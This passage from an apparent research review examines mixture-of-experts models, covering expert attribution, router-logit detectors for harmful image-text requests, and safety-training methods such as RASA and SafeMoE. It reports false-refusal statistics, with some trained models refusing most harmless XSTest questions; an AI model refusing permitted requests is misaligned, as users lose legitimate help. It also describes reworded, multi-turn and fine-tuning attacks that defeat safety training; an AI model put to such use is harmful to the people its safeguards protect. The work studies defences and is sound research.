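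The count also overstates the variety because some experts may run on almost every input. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) defines a "standing committee" of experts that rank among the most heavily weighted in more than 80% of subject areas. If three of the eight places in a layer always went to the same three experts, the number of possible sets would fall from 1.43 trillion to 235 million.

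Auditors can also test pairs of experts within a layer, which is more realistic than testing complete routes. A layer with 128 experts has 8,128 possible pairs, and a token routed to eight experts exercises 28 of them. A million tokens would exercise each pair about 3,400 times on average, although some pairs would still be rare. This would reveal many interactions between two experts but could miss those that need three or more.

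### Circuit tracing in a dense vision-language model

Unlike ablation, which tests chosen parts of a model, circuit tracing maps how a model's many small parts combine to produce an answer. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied it to Gemma-3-4B, a dense model that takes images and text as input.

They first trained a transcoder for each of the model's 34 feed-forward networks. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a network's output from that network's input instead of reproducing a single vector. Each transcoder had 163,840 features, at most 48 of which were active for any one token. The training data combined plain text, captioned photographs, and questions about images. They then replaced the original networks with the transcoders. Any part of the original output that a transcoder fails to reproduce appears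 in the analysis as an error node, so gaps in the explanation stay visible.

For each prompt, the researchers froze the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at the values they had on that prompt. This makes the model linear, so the contribution of one feature to a later one is

*A* = *a* × *w*,

where *a* is the first feature's activation and *w* measures how strongly the second responds to it. If a feature for round shapes has an activation of 3 and a *w* of 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to a later feature for planets. All such contributions, including those from error nodes, add up to the later feature's input. Together they form an attribution graph that leads from the image and text tokens to the predicted word.

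Human experts grouped features with similar roles into a simpler circuit. Yang and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the activations of chosen features and observing how the output changed. They found that features combining visual and verbal meaning appeared only in the later layers, and they traced cases such as an association between Mars and space shuttles. However, they ran these tests on the model with transcoders, so the original model might respond differently.

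### Replacing a bank of experts

In a mixture of experts, researchers have to freeze the routers too. With the selected experts and their routing weights fixed, a graph can show how those experts produced an answer, but not why the routers selected them. Router logits are linear in the hidden state, so researchers could add them to the graph and calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to them. This calculation fails when a change to a feature is large enough to switch which experts are selected, so researchers would need to repeat each test with the routers unfrozen.

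Researchers also have to decide whether to train one transcoder per layer or one per expert. A transcoder for the whole layer has to reproduce the jumps between experts, and its features don't belong to any particular expert. Training one per expert keeps the experts separate, but Qwen3-VL would need 6,144 transcoders, each trained on an average of 6.25% of the tokens.

The size of the transcoders is another obstacle. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the network has neurons. Each layer of Qwen3-VL has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, or 98,304 neurons in total, so its transcoder would need at least 393,216 features. With two vectors of 2,048 numbers per feature, transcoders of that size for all 48 layers would have about 77 billion parameters, two and a half times as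 many as the language model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore recommend working directly with the neurons in mixtures of experts. In dense models, they found that many transcoder features nearly duplicated single neurons, and that in late layers these features often accounted for more than half of all feature activity. They also trained transcoders on one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 131,584 expert neurons. Training took a lot of compute, yet only 25.6% of the neurons had a matching feature, or 44.0% when training started from the neurons' own directions.

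They then built attribution graphs from neurons for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, using 23 short text prompts that included code, facts and arithmetic. For each layer, they added up the influence of each expert's neurons on the output. They measured how unequal these totals were with the Gini index, which is 0 if all experts have equal influence and approaches 1 if a single expert has all of it. The average index was 0.92, compared with 0.62 when they divided each neuron's influence evenly among the eight active experts. In a layer, one or two experts accounted for most of the influence that went through routed experts.

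The shared expert often had more influence than all the routed experts combined. When Shabalin and Piotrowski pruned the graph to its most influential parts, no neurons from routed experts remained in layers 25 to 29. They suggest that either the routed experts matter little in some layers or the method underestimates their influence, and they describe the work on experts as preliminary. If the first explanation is right, a routing log omits the most influential expert in many layers, because the router doesn't select the shared expert.

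### The case for experts as ready-made units

The opposing view is that experts spare researchers much of this work, because training has already divided the model into parts they can inspect. Within a layer, the experts' contributions add up exactly, without a transcoder or error node. An expert that isn't selected for a token contributes nothing to it in that layer, and dense models offer no comparable guarantee. In Qwen3-VL, this guarantee rules out direct contributions to any one token from 5,760 of the 6,144 experts, though they may have affected it through other tokens.

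Routing also makes experiments easier, since researchers can switch experts on and off through the router without editing the experts' weights. The neurons inside experts may be more specific than those in dense models. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested two-word phrases in Gemma 4 and found neurons that responded to the exact phrase for 20.1% of them, compared with almost none in a dense Gemma model.

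These advantages make it easy to rule experts out, but they help less in explaining what the remaining 384 did. If an expert handles bruises, diodes and computer code, an auditor who finds it in the log still has several possible explanations of what it did. Two research groups have tried to solve this problem by designing experts that are easier to interpret.

### Very small experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, reduced each expert to a single neuron. It responds to one direction in the token's vector and writes along one direction:

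*E*(*h*) = *u* × SiLU(*d* · *h*),

where *d* is the direction it responds to, *u* is the direction it writes, and SiLU is a simple nonlinear function. Each of the model's eight layers has 1,024 such experts. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and favours experts whose direction is close to the token's. The researchers call this geometric routing.

To label an expert, Ternovtsii and Bilak multiplied its output direction *u* by the model's output matrix and looked at the ten words the expert promoted most. About 15% of the 8,192 experts had a single clear meaning, such as European capitals or words like "before" and "after". Another 8% turned one kind of content into another, 12% absorbed very common tokens and formatting fragments, and 65% had several meanings. A single output direction therefore doesn't guarantee a single meaning, although Ternovtsii and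 Bilak describe such experts as having one by construction.

Some of the labels predicted the effects of ablation. Blocking one expert labelled for time words lowered the probability of such words by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking one labelled for place words lowered the probability of those words by 23%. Blocking random experts had no effect. Blocking the experts labelled for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

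The models had only 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia text. An expert in Qwen3-VL has 768 neurons, so this experiment is closer to a study of neurons than of today's much larger experts. Splitting Qwen3-VL's experts in the same way would produce 4.7 million of them, and an ordinary router would need about 9.7 billion parameters to score them all. The 64-dimensional space would cut that to roughly 0.3 billion, but nobody has shown that such a model would train well.

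### Groups of experts for each subject

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) keeps experts at ordinary size and trains them to form groups. During training, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens in a document and keeps the highest-scoring experts as a pool. It then selects eight experts for each token from that pool. The pool's size varies at random from 8 experts to all 127 routed ones, and different documents can use different pools. The training uses no subject labels. Restricting each document to a pool conflicts with load balancing over small batches, which spreads each document's tokens across many experts, so *EMO* balances the load over many documents at once.

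Researchers trained a text model called EMO with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. Its experts formed groups for subjects such as health and US politics, while the expert groups in an otherwise identical ordinary model handled tokens with shared features, such as being a preposition. When the researchers kept only the 25% of each model's experts most relevant to a subject, scores on that subject fell by about 1 percentage point for EMO and about 10 for the ordinary model. With 12.5% of the experts, the losses were 3 and 15 points. With all its experts, EMO scored up to 1.9 points lower than the ordinary model on four of five groups of tests and slightly higher on the fifth.

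These results show that a group of experts is enough to handle its subject. Attribution also requires testing whether the model loses its medical knowledge when researchers remove the health group. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest, as future work, switching off groups for risky subjects and monitoring for mismatches, such as a mathematics question that activates creative-writing experts. Tracing an output to a pool of 32 experts per layer is also coarse.

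### Has any of this worked at the size of deployed multimodal models?

No one has yet shown that either design works in a deployed multimodal model, or traced an answer about an image through a mixture of experts.

| Work | Model | Total parameters | Routed experts per layer | Inputs studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | none | Images and text |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion | 128 | Text |
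| Ternovtsii and Bilak | Trained for the study | about 0.08 billion | 1,024 | Text |
| Wang, Bhagia and Min | EMO | 14 billion | 127 | Text |

EMO is much the larger of the two models with experts designed to be interpretable, but it has only about half as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and Kimi K3 is 200 times the size of EMO. EMO's training rule also raises a problem for multimodal models, because a document with both pictures and text would have one pool of experts for both. This could work against the separate image and text experts that tend to develop otherwise.

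Tracing is easier to extend to images than training is, because Gemma 4 26B-A4B already accepts images. Researchers could build neuron graphs for image prompts without training a new model. They might find that the routed experts have more influence with image prompts than with text prompts, since removal tests by Ge and colleagues showed that Gemma 4 relies heavily on those experts for image tokens.

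## Do routes reveal that a request combining image and text is harmful?

Router logits contain strong signs that a request is harmful, even when the image and the question are each harmless alone. A simple classifier trained on these logits cut the safety errors of two multimodal models from 33.6% and 67.8% to about 5%. However, hidden states contain the same information, and a classifier can recognise many of the benchmark's harmful requests from the question's wording. The result is therefore weak evidence that router logits reflect how image and text combine, and even weaker evidence that experts play any role in this.

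### Harmless apart, harmful together

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the best camera settings to photograph moving trains. If the attached picture shows a rail yard from above, the model can simply answer. If it shows that the photographer is standing on the track, a good answer starts with a warning. Neither a question about cameras nor a picture of a railway is harmful, so a filter that checks them separately will miss the danger.

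Models often misclassify requests that are harmful only because of how the image and text combine. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested seventeen models on classifying image-text pairs by safety. Accuracy was around 90% when the image and the text were both clearly harmful, but only about 20% to 55% when only the combination was harmful. In 34% of the errors on combined requests, the model had classified the image and the text correctly when each was taken separately.

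In *HoliSafe*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 14,246 requests covering five kinds of image-text combination. Each kind is usually abbreviated to three letters, which describe the image, the text and the two together, in that order, as safe (S) or unsafe (U).

| Category | Image | Question | Mild illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | Safe | Safe | A garden, and a question about which plants would suit it |
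| SSU | Safe | Safe | A company badge, and a question about making one that looks the same |
| SUU | Safe | Unsafe | A railway station, and a question about how to disrupt it |
| USU | Unsafe | Safe | A street fight, and a question about what is happening |
| UUU | Unsafe | Unsafe | A picture mocking a colleague, and a request for more ways to upset them |

Only the first category is safe overall.

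### A detector built on router logits

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, used these categories to test Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Kimi-VL-A3B. They ran each model normally on the image and question and recorded the router logits for the last token of the prompt, whose vector reflects both. In Qwen3-VL, this gives 6,144 logits, one per expert.

The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values while the model itself stays unchanged. It rescales each logit using its average and spread in the training data, then computes

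*P*(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + Σ *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ))),

where the *x*ᵢ are the rescaled logits and training sets the weights *a*ᵢ and the offset *b*. If the sum in the inner brackets is −1, the probability is 0.27, and if it is 0, the probability is 0.5. At 0.4 or above, the system starts the answer with a fixed refusal. Below 0.4, the model answers normally and may still refuse by itself. The check takes very little extra computation, because the model has to calculate the logits anyway.

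Yang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 requests from each category and 200 ordinary questions about photographs. The first row of the table gives false-refusal rates and the next four give attack success rates. The overall error is the average of all five.

| Category | Qwen3-VL alone | With detector | Kimi-VL alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 3.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
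| SSU | 50.5% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| SUU | 15.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 0.5% |
| USU | 84.5% | 14.5% | 93.0% | 13.5% |
| UUU | 15.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| Overall error | 33.6% | 4.4% | 67.8% | 5.4% |

The detector did much better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Instructions to consider safety reduced Qwen3-VL's overall error to 23.1% at best, and fine-tuning on examples of good refusals reduced Kimi-VL's to 25.0%. But overall error is a lenient measure because four of the five categories are harmful. A system that refused every request would have an overall error of 20%, lower than any of these alternatives.

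The attack success rates of the unaided models are probably too high. Yang and colleagues mostly identified refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses answers that decline in other words. Lee and colleagues compared this kind of string matching with AI judges. For one model, InternVL2.5-8B, the average attack success rate was 88.6% by string matching and 63.3% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge, although both methods ranked models in nearly the same order. Some labels are also debatable. One SSU request is for a funny caption for a picture of a parking space reserved for wheelchair users, and only a refusal counts as correct. Yang and colleagues warn that agreeing with the labels is not the same as preventing harm.

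The detector also worked on two collections of harmful requests it had not been trained on, MISHard and part of MM-SafetyBench. Attack success fell to zero on both, from 57% and 23% in Qwen3-VL and from 97% and 82% in Kimi-VL. These tests contained no harmless requests, so a detector that flagged anything unfamiliar would have done equally well. However, the models still answered many questions correctly on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images, which makes it less likely that the detector was flagging anything unfamiliar.

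### What the detector costs

The models did lose some accuracy on MMMU, with Qwen3-VL's score falling from 43.0% to 41.5% and Kimi-VL's from 43% to 37%. The detector doesn't change the model's answers to questions it lets through, so apart from random variation between runs, the losses must come from refused exam questions. If Kimi-VL's detector refused easy and hard questions equally often, a six-point fall would mean it refused about 14% of them, close to its 12% false-refusal rate on HoliSafe.

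False refusals matter more in ordinary use, where most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, split evenly among the four unsafe categories. With the detector, Kimi-VL would refuse about 96 of these and 1,188 of the 9,900 harmless requests, or about twelve harmless requests for every harmful one. Without the detector, it would refuse 297 harmless requests. The refusals can also look arbitrary to users, as when Qwen3-VL's detector blocked a question about the type of house in a picture.

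Developers can raise the threshold without retraining. A higher threshold reduces false refusals but lets more harmful requests through. The trade-off is worst for USU requests, where only the image is unsafe. Even at the chosen threshold, the models answered 14.5% and 13.5% of these requests.

### Would the question alone be enough?

The SSU results may not show that router logits capture the combined meaning of image and text, because the way Lee and colleagues built HoliSafe allows a simpler explanation. They had GPT-4o write one SSS, one SSU and one SUU question for each safe image, and one USU and one UUU question for each unsafe image. SSS and SSU requests therefore use the same images, and only the wording of the question can separate them. No request with an unsafe image is labelled safe. A detector could therefore do well by spotting either a suspicious kind of question or an unsafe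 image, without relating the two.

Barrios and Barrios showed that the questions alone reveal much about whether a request is SSS or SSU. They removed the images and had fourteen small open models rate how risky each request was. The best model gave a random SSU question a higher risk score than a random SSS question 91% of the time. Seven of the models separated the two categories better without the image than with it. These were the models' own ratings, so the experiment shows that the text contains a cue, but not that the router-logit detector relies on it.

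An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that routes do reveal this, at least in part. They retrained the Qwen3-VL detector, leaving out one unsafe category at a time. Without USU examples, the attack success rate on USU requests rose from 14.5% to 83.4%, almost the same as with no detector (84.5%). All the harmful requests left in the training data had questions that could reveal the harm, so the detector hardly needed the image to identify them. Leaving out SSU raised that category's rate from 2% to 32%, while SUU and UUU requests remained easy to detect even when left out. The full detector catches most USU requests, so the logits do contain information about images, but the detector learns to use it only from examples that require it.

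Probes on text models have failed in a similar way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of dense models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the sentence structure, turning instructions for a weapon into instructions for baking bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. On the original data, a method that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes.

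The router-logit detector transferred to new harmful requests far better than these probes. But Yang and colleagues did not test harmless requests with suspicious wording, which a detector that relies on phrasing would wrongly flag. MMMU's exam questions are a poor substitute because they rarely resemble requests for help with a crime.

A test of whether the detector recognises combinations should keep the question fixed and change only the picture, as in the example of the trains. MSSBench's chat section and VSCBench both do this. However, Barrios and Barrios found that the unsafe pictures in MSSBench's chat section tend to be larger, so labelling every picture more than 640 pixels long as unsafe is right 82.3% of the time. Qwen3-VL turns larger pictures into more tokens, so its router logits might also encode size. A corrected set of 88 pairs removes this cue. The test should also include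 unsafe images in requests that deserve an answer, such as a question about when a violent historical event took place. Palaskar and colleagues' collection includes such cases, but HoliSafe does not.

### The hidden state contains everything the logits do

Router logits can't contain any information that is missing from the hidden state, because the router calculates them as *r* = *Wh*. A linear probe on one layer's logits is also a linear probe on that layer's hidden state:

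Σ *a*ᵢ*r*ᵢ = *a* · (*Wh*) = (*W*ᵀ*a*) · *h*,

where *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and two experts have the router rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1). A probe that gives their logits weights of 0.5 and 2 is the same as a probe on the hidden state with weights of

0.5 × (1, 0, 2) + 2 × (0, 1, −1) = (0.5, 2, −1).

The reverse isn't true, since many probes on Qwen3-VL's 2,048-number hidden state have no equivalent on the 128 logits.

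Yang and colleagues compared a hidden-state probe with a router-logit probe in Qwen3-VL, and they acknowledge that the safety information isn't unique to the router. The hidden-state probe had an overall error of 5.3%, compared with 4.4% for the router-logit probe. Its false refusal rate on safe requests was also higher, at 9.5% compared with 5.5%. The two probes detected harmful requests about equally well.

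This comparison isn't fair, however, because the hidden-state probe used only the final layer, while the router-logit probe used all 48. Some of the router's advantage may come from the extra layers. The rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each category had 200 test requests, although the paper reports 1,000. If so, the gap in false refusals is small, at eight requests. A fairer test would give both probes the same layers and choose each one's threshold separately. Router logits would still be much easier to store, since they take up 6,144 numbers, compared with 98,304 for the hidden states of all 48 layers.

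The detector uses the logits of every expert in a layer, including the 120 that did not run, so its input is more than the route in the strict sense. An ordinary routing log records only which experts were selected, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether that is enough to detect harmful requests. An auditor who wants to use this method should therefore record all the logits.

### Does refusal have a location?

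If a few experts were responsible for safety, strengthening them should make a model refuse more harmful requests. Yang and colleagues looked for such experts by comparing each expert's average logit on harmful requests the model refused with its average on harmful requests it answered. They favoured experts with a large difference whose logits changed little between refused and answered safe requests. They added the difference, multiplied by 2 or 5, to the chosen experts' logits while the model ran. If an expert averaged 1.2 on refused harmful requests and 0.9 on answered ones, the stronger setting would raise its logit by 1.5.

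The boost barely reduced overall error, which fell at best from 33.6% to 32.1% in Qwen3-VL and from 67.8% to 67.25% in Kimi-VL. It had a clearer effect on MISHard, where Qwen3-VL's attack success rate fell from 57% to 42.5%.

The detector's signal, by contrast, is spread widely. Yang and colleagues trained versions on parts of Qwen3-VL or on a few experts per layer.

| Logits used | False refusals (SSS) | Attack success (SSU) | Attack success (USU) |
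|---|---|---|---|
| All layers and experts | 5.5% | 2.0% | 14.5% |
| Early layers only | 14.5% | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| Middle layers only | 9.5% | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| Late layers only | 5.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Eight experts per layer with the largest weights | 8.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Eight random experts per layer | 10.7% | 2.6% | 17.0% |

The logits of eight randomly chosen experts per layer were enough to detect nearly all SSU requests. This makes sense if the information is in the hidden state, because each logit is a different weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers. A few hundred of these sums can reveal a feature spread across the hidden state, whatever the corresponding experts do. This result is evidence that the signal isn't confined to particular experts, but it gives no reason to think that the experts themselves handle safety.

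Yang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between an expert's boosting score and the size of its weight in the detector. They think this helps explain why the signal is easier to observe than to control. But the boosting score separates harmful requests that the model refused from harmful requests that it answered, while the detector separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The detector's weights are also a poor guide to which logits are informative, because its training penalises large weights. If ten logits carried identical information, each would get only a tenth of the weight that a single one would need.

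In text-only models, *SAFEX* (2025) reports that refusal depends heavily on a small set of experts. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut and Wheeler (2026) describe refusal as less concentrated, spread unevenly across the model with no single mechanism, and report that its signals differ from those in the routing.

These findings can all be true, because recognising harm and refusing are different steps. Suppose every layer's hidden state indicates that a request is harmful, but only three experts turn this information into a refusal. A probe could then detect harmful requests from almost any set of logits, while refusal would depend on those three experts. Boosting them might still achieve little if they already run on the requests that the model fails to refuse and something else prevents the refusal. The findings could also differ because some models are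 text-only and others multimodal, or because each group chose its experts differently.

Recognition of harm therefore doesn't seem to be confined to a small part of Qwen3-VL. We don't yet know whether refusal is confined this way in multimodal models, which is a problem for proposals to limit safety training to selected experts. The failed boost is weak evidence that it isn't, since Yang and colleagues may have chosen the wrong experts or boosted them by the wrong amount.

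### Does the model use what the detector finds?

A probe can find information that does not affect the model's behaviour. Qwen3-VL answered half of the SSU requests, even though the detector flagged nearly all of them from the model's logits. Information that could have identified those requests as harmful was present before the model wrote its first word, but it did not lead to a refusal.

Barrios and Barrios found a similar gap in Qwen3.5-2B, a small dense model. They gave it 600 pairs of requests and asked it to label each request safe or unsafe. Both requests in a pair had the same question, but one picture showed a dangerous scene and the other a safe one. The model gave the dangerous scene a higher probability of being unsafe in 88% of pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40%. In most of the other pairs, it labelled both safe. When it answered the questions in a sample of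 150 pairs instead of labelling them, it mentioned a risk for 55% of the dangerous scenes and 45% of the safe ones.

Researchers could test whether Qwen3-VL uses the detector's signal by strengthening the corresponding direction in the hidden state, *W*ᵀ*a* adjusted for the rescaling, while holding the routes fixed. If the model then refused more harmful requests but no more harmless ones, the signal would have a causal effect on refusals that doesn't depend on which experts run. If refusals didn't change, the detector would still be a useful filter, but it would not explain why the model refuses some requests and answers others.

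## Does safety training change the experts or only the routes?

Safety training can change either the experts or the routes, and we can't tell which from a model's refusal rate. In the most direct test so far, fine-tuning taught a small text model to refuse almost every attack prompt. When researchers then forced the model back onto its old routes, between half and three quarters of the improvement disappeared. Later fine-tuning for other purposes can also shift the routes of harmful requests, and the model may then start answering them again.

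### One score, two possible changes

Suppose a layer has two experts and sends each harmful request to one of them. Expert 1 refuses 95% of the harmful requests it receives, and expert 2 refuses 5%. The router sends 20% of these requests to expert 1 and 80% to expert 2, so the model refuses

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 23%.

Developers then train the model on examples of refusals. The training loss falls whenever refusals become more likely, whatever the cause. Training could change expert 2 until it refuses 89% of the harmful requests it receives, or it could leave both experts unchanged and change the router so that 94% of harmful requests go to expert 1. Either way, the model would refuse about 90% of harmful requests.

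| | Refusals in a normal test | Refusals with the old routes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 23% |
| Expert 2 changed | 90% | 90% |
| Only the router changed | 90% | 23% |

If safety training changed only the router, expert 2 still answers 95% of the harmful requests that reach it. An unusual wording or a later round of training could send more requests to it. The example is much simpler than a real model, in which a refusal depends on many experts and on attention.

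### Putting the old routes back

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, applied the test in the last column to OLMoE. They fine-tuned all of the model's parameters so that it would refuse harmful requests that attackers had reworded to get past its safety training. For each test prompt, they recorded the routes that the original model used while reading it. They then forced the fine-tuned model to use those routes while reading the prompt, but let it use its own routes while writing the answer.

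The table gives attack success rates for three types of attack, converted from the reported share of harmless answers. The last column is the drop in attack success that remained with the old routes, divided by the drop in the normal test.

| Attack type | Before training | After training | After training, old routes | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53% | 1% | 39% | 27% |
| B | 90% | 0% | 46% | 49% |
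| C | 76% | 0% | 45% | 41% |

In Mixtral, restoring the routes used before safety fine-tuning raised attack success by about 40 percentage points. Liang and colleagues call this reliance on routing changes an alignment shortcut and say it also occurs in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They acknowledge that fine-tuning repaired some experts too, since part of the safety gain remained even with the old routes.

The test shows that the gain depended on the new routes, but not that the experts stayed the same. Fine-tuning may have changed some experts to produce refusals and also routed more harmful requests to them. Restoring the old routes would then bypass those experts and hide the change. Forcing the old routes may also disrupt the model in general, because its other parts have adapted to the new ones. Running harmless prompts with the old routes forced would measure that disruption.

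The routes also changed less than in the two-expert example. The fine-tuned model used the experts most associated with successful attacks only 15% to 18% less often than the original did, so it had not simply learned to avoid them.

The training was crude. Versions of OLMoE fine-tuned this way refused 72% to 100% of the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, and their scores on school mathematics fell from 62% to between 1% and 37%. Developers normally mix ordinary conversations into safety training, which may make the shortcut smaller.

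### Training experts and routers in turn

Liang and colleagues propose RASA, which trains experts and routers separately over three rounds so that safety training can't change only the routes.

1. The researchers pair harmful requests that the model refuses with reworded versions that it answers. They check the model's responses again in every round and discard pairs that no longer fit.
2. They calculate how much more often each expert runs on the answered versions. If an expert runs on 30% of these and 12% of the refused ones, its score is 0.18. They select the highest-scoring 10% to 15% of experts per layer.
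3. They freeze the routers and all the other experts, and train the selected experts to refuse the reworded requests.
4. They freeze all the experts and train the routers, so that the reworded requests take routes similar to those of the refused versions.

The loss in the last step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over layers:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert *i* on the refused versions, and *q*ᵢ is the same average on the reworded ones. With two experts, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the refused versions and 0.4 and 0.6 for the reworded ones give a loss of 0.18.

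Restoring OLMoE's old routes after RASA raised attack success only from 0% to between 4% and 6%. RASA trains only the experts and routers, so nearly all of its gain must come from the experts. The next table shows results after training on all three types of attack together.

| Model | Attack success (A, B, C) | False refusals | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 53%, 90%, 76% | 17% | 62% |
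| OLMoE, RASA | 0%, 0%, 2% | 24% | 71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 96%, 96%, 91% | 5% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RASA | 0%, 0%, 0% | 24% | 92% |

Mixtral's attack success rate fell to 3% or less, and its false refusal rate was about 19%. All three models mostly kept their general ability. Liang and colleagues don't consider OLMoE's higher mathematics score a real improvement, because RASA uses no general training data. They call the rise in false refusals modest, but Qwen3's rate almost quintupled.

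When an automated attacker spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, 80% of attacks on the RASA version of OLMoE still succeeded. A variant trained on such conversations reduced the success rate to about half.

### Did RASA repair the right experts?

Two experiments on OLMoE support RASA's choice of which experts to train. When the researchers restored the selected experts' old weights, attack success rose from 0% to 69%. Copying the retrained experts into the original model reduced its attack success from 90% to 26%. When the researchers restored random experts instead, attack success reached only 8%, but this comparison is less informative because RASA trains only the selected experts, so most of the random ones had never changed.

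Training random experts from the start stopped the targeted attacks too, but it raised false refusals by 22 to 72 percentage points compared with RASA. Liang and colleagues take this as more evidence of the routing shortcut. A simpler explanation is that training almost any tenth of the experts can teach a model to refuse indiscriminately. Choosing the experts carefully would then matter mainly for keeping the model useful.

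When they skipped the expert step and trained only the routers, so that reworded requests took routes like those of refused requests, attacks A and B still succeeded 82% and 92% of the time in OLMoE. Similar routes were not enough to make the model refuse. A router trained directly to produce refusals might do better, but the result suggests that full fine-tuning worked by changing both the routes and other parameters.

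### Later training can move the routes again

Even if safety training works, later training can undo it. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, studied how fine-tuning changes the routes in an aligned model, meaning one that has already had safety training. They measured this routing drift with the same divergence RASA uses. Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the aligned model's router assigns to expert *i* for the last token of a harmful request, and *q*ᵢ is the probability after fine-tuning.

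In three text models, drift and harmful answers increased together as training went on. This happened even with ordinary instruction data, though harmful data had a much larger effect. The correlation alone is weak evidence that drift causes harmful answers, because anything that grows steadily during training would correlate with them.

Kim and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift. Their method, SafeMoE, adds a penalty to fine-tuning:

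penalty = average of Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) over harmful requests and layers,

with every router logit divided by a number τ before the softmax. A τ below 1 makes the penalty concentrate on the highest-ranked experts. Take the earlier example with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and suppose that fine-tuning swaps the first two. The penalty is 0.39 with τ = 1 and 1.46 with τ = 0.5. The router still selects experts 1 and 2 in both cases, so drift can be large even when a log of selected experts shows no change.

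The method needs only 100 harmful requests. It stores the aligned model's routing for them in advance and applies the penalty about once per pass through the training data, which adds roughly 2% to training time.

The researchers fine-tuned the first three models below on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples, and the other five on 500 harmful examples alone. The figures are attack success rates.

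| Model | Aligned | After fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 7% | 78% | 8% |

The penalty lowered summarisation scores by one point at most. It worked less well when OLMoE learned to write database queries, with attack success falling from 64% to 17%.

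These runs trained only small add-on matrices in the attention layers, so the weights of the experts and routers did not change. The routes still drifted because the changes to attention altered the hidden states that the routers score. An auditor who compared every expert and router before and after the harmful fine-tuning would find identical weights, even though the model had gone from answering none of the harmful requests to answering 62% of them.

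This also complicates the explanation of why SafeMoE works. Keeping the routing logits close to their old values forces the hidden states to stay similar too, at least in the directions that affect routing. The penalty might therefore preserve refusals by preserving the model's representation of harm, and the routes might stay similar only as a by-product. Researchers could test this by giving a harmfully fine-tuned model the aligned model's routes and checking whether it refuses again.

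Preserving old routes can't prevent harmful answers that the aligned model already gave. When Liang and colleagues tested SafeMoE against their three attacks on OLMoE, attack success fell by only 6 to 8 percentage points. In their test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, false refusals rose from 5% to 23%, an effect that Kim and colleagues did not measure.

The two groups also point to different parts of OLMoE. RASA mostly selected experts in the first four of the model's 16 layers, while routing drift was largest in the last few. Penalising drift only in the upper half of the layers worked about as well as penalising it in all of them. Part of the discrepancy arises because RASA selects experts separately for each batch, which favours early layers because their routing varies most between batches. When Liang and colleagues averaged the scores over all batches, the top experts were spread almost evenly across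 the layers.

### Training the expert that always runs

Developers can also limit safety training to the shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trains only add-on matrices in these experts, using pairs of safe and unsafe answers to make the safe one relatively more likely.

In four models tested with text prompts, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests fell substantially, for example from 61.3% to 8.5% in DeepSeekMoE and from 5.8% to 1.1% in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Average scores on five ability tests fell by less than one percentage point. The defence was less effective against requests written to evade refusal, where DeepSeekMoE's rate fell from 70.1% to 46.8%. After harmful fine-tuning, DeepSeekMoE still answered 86.5% of harmful requests, compared with 94.1% without the defence.

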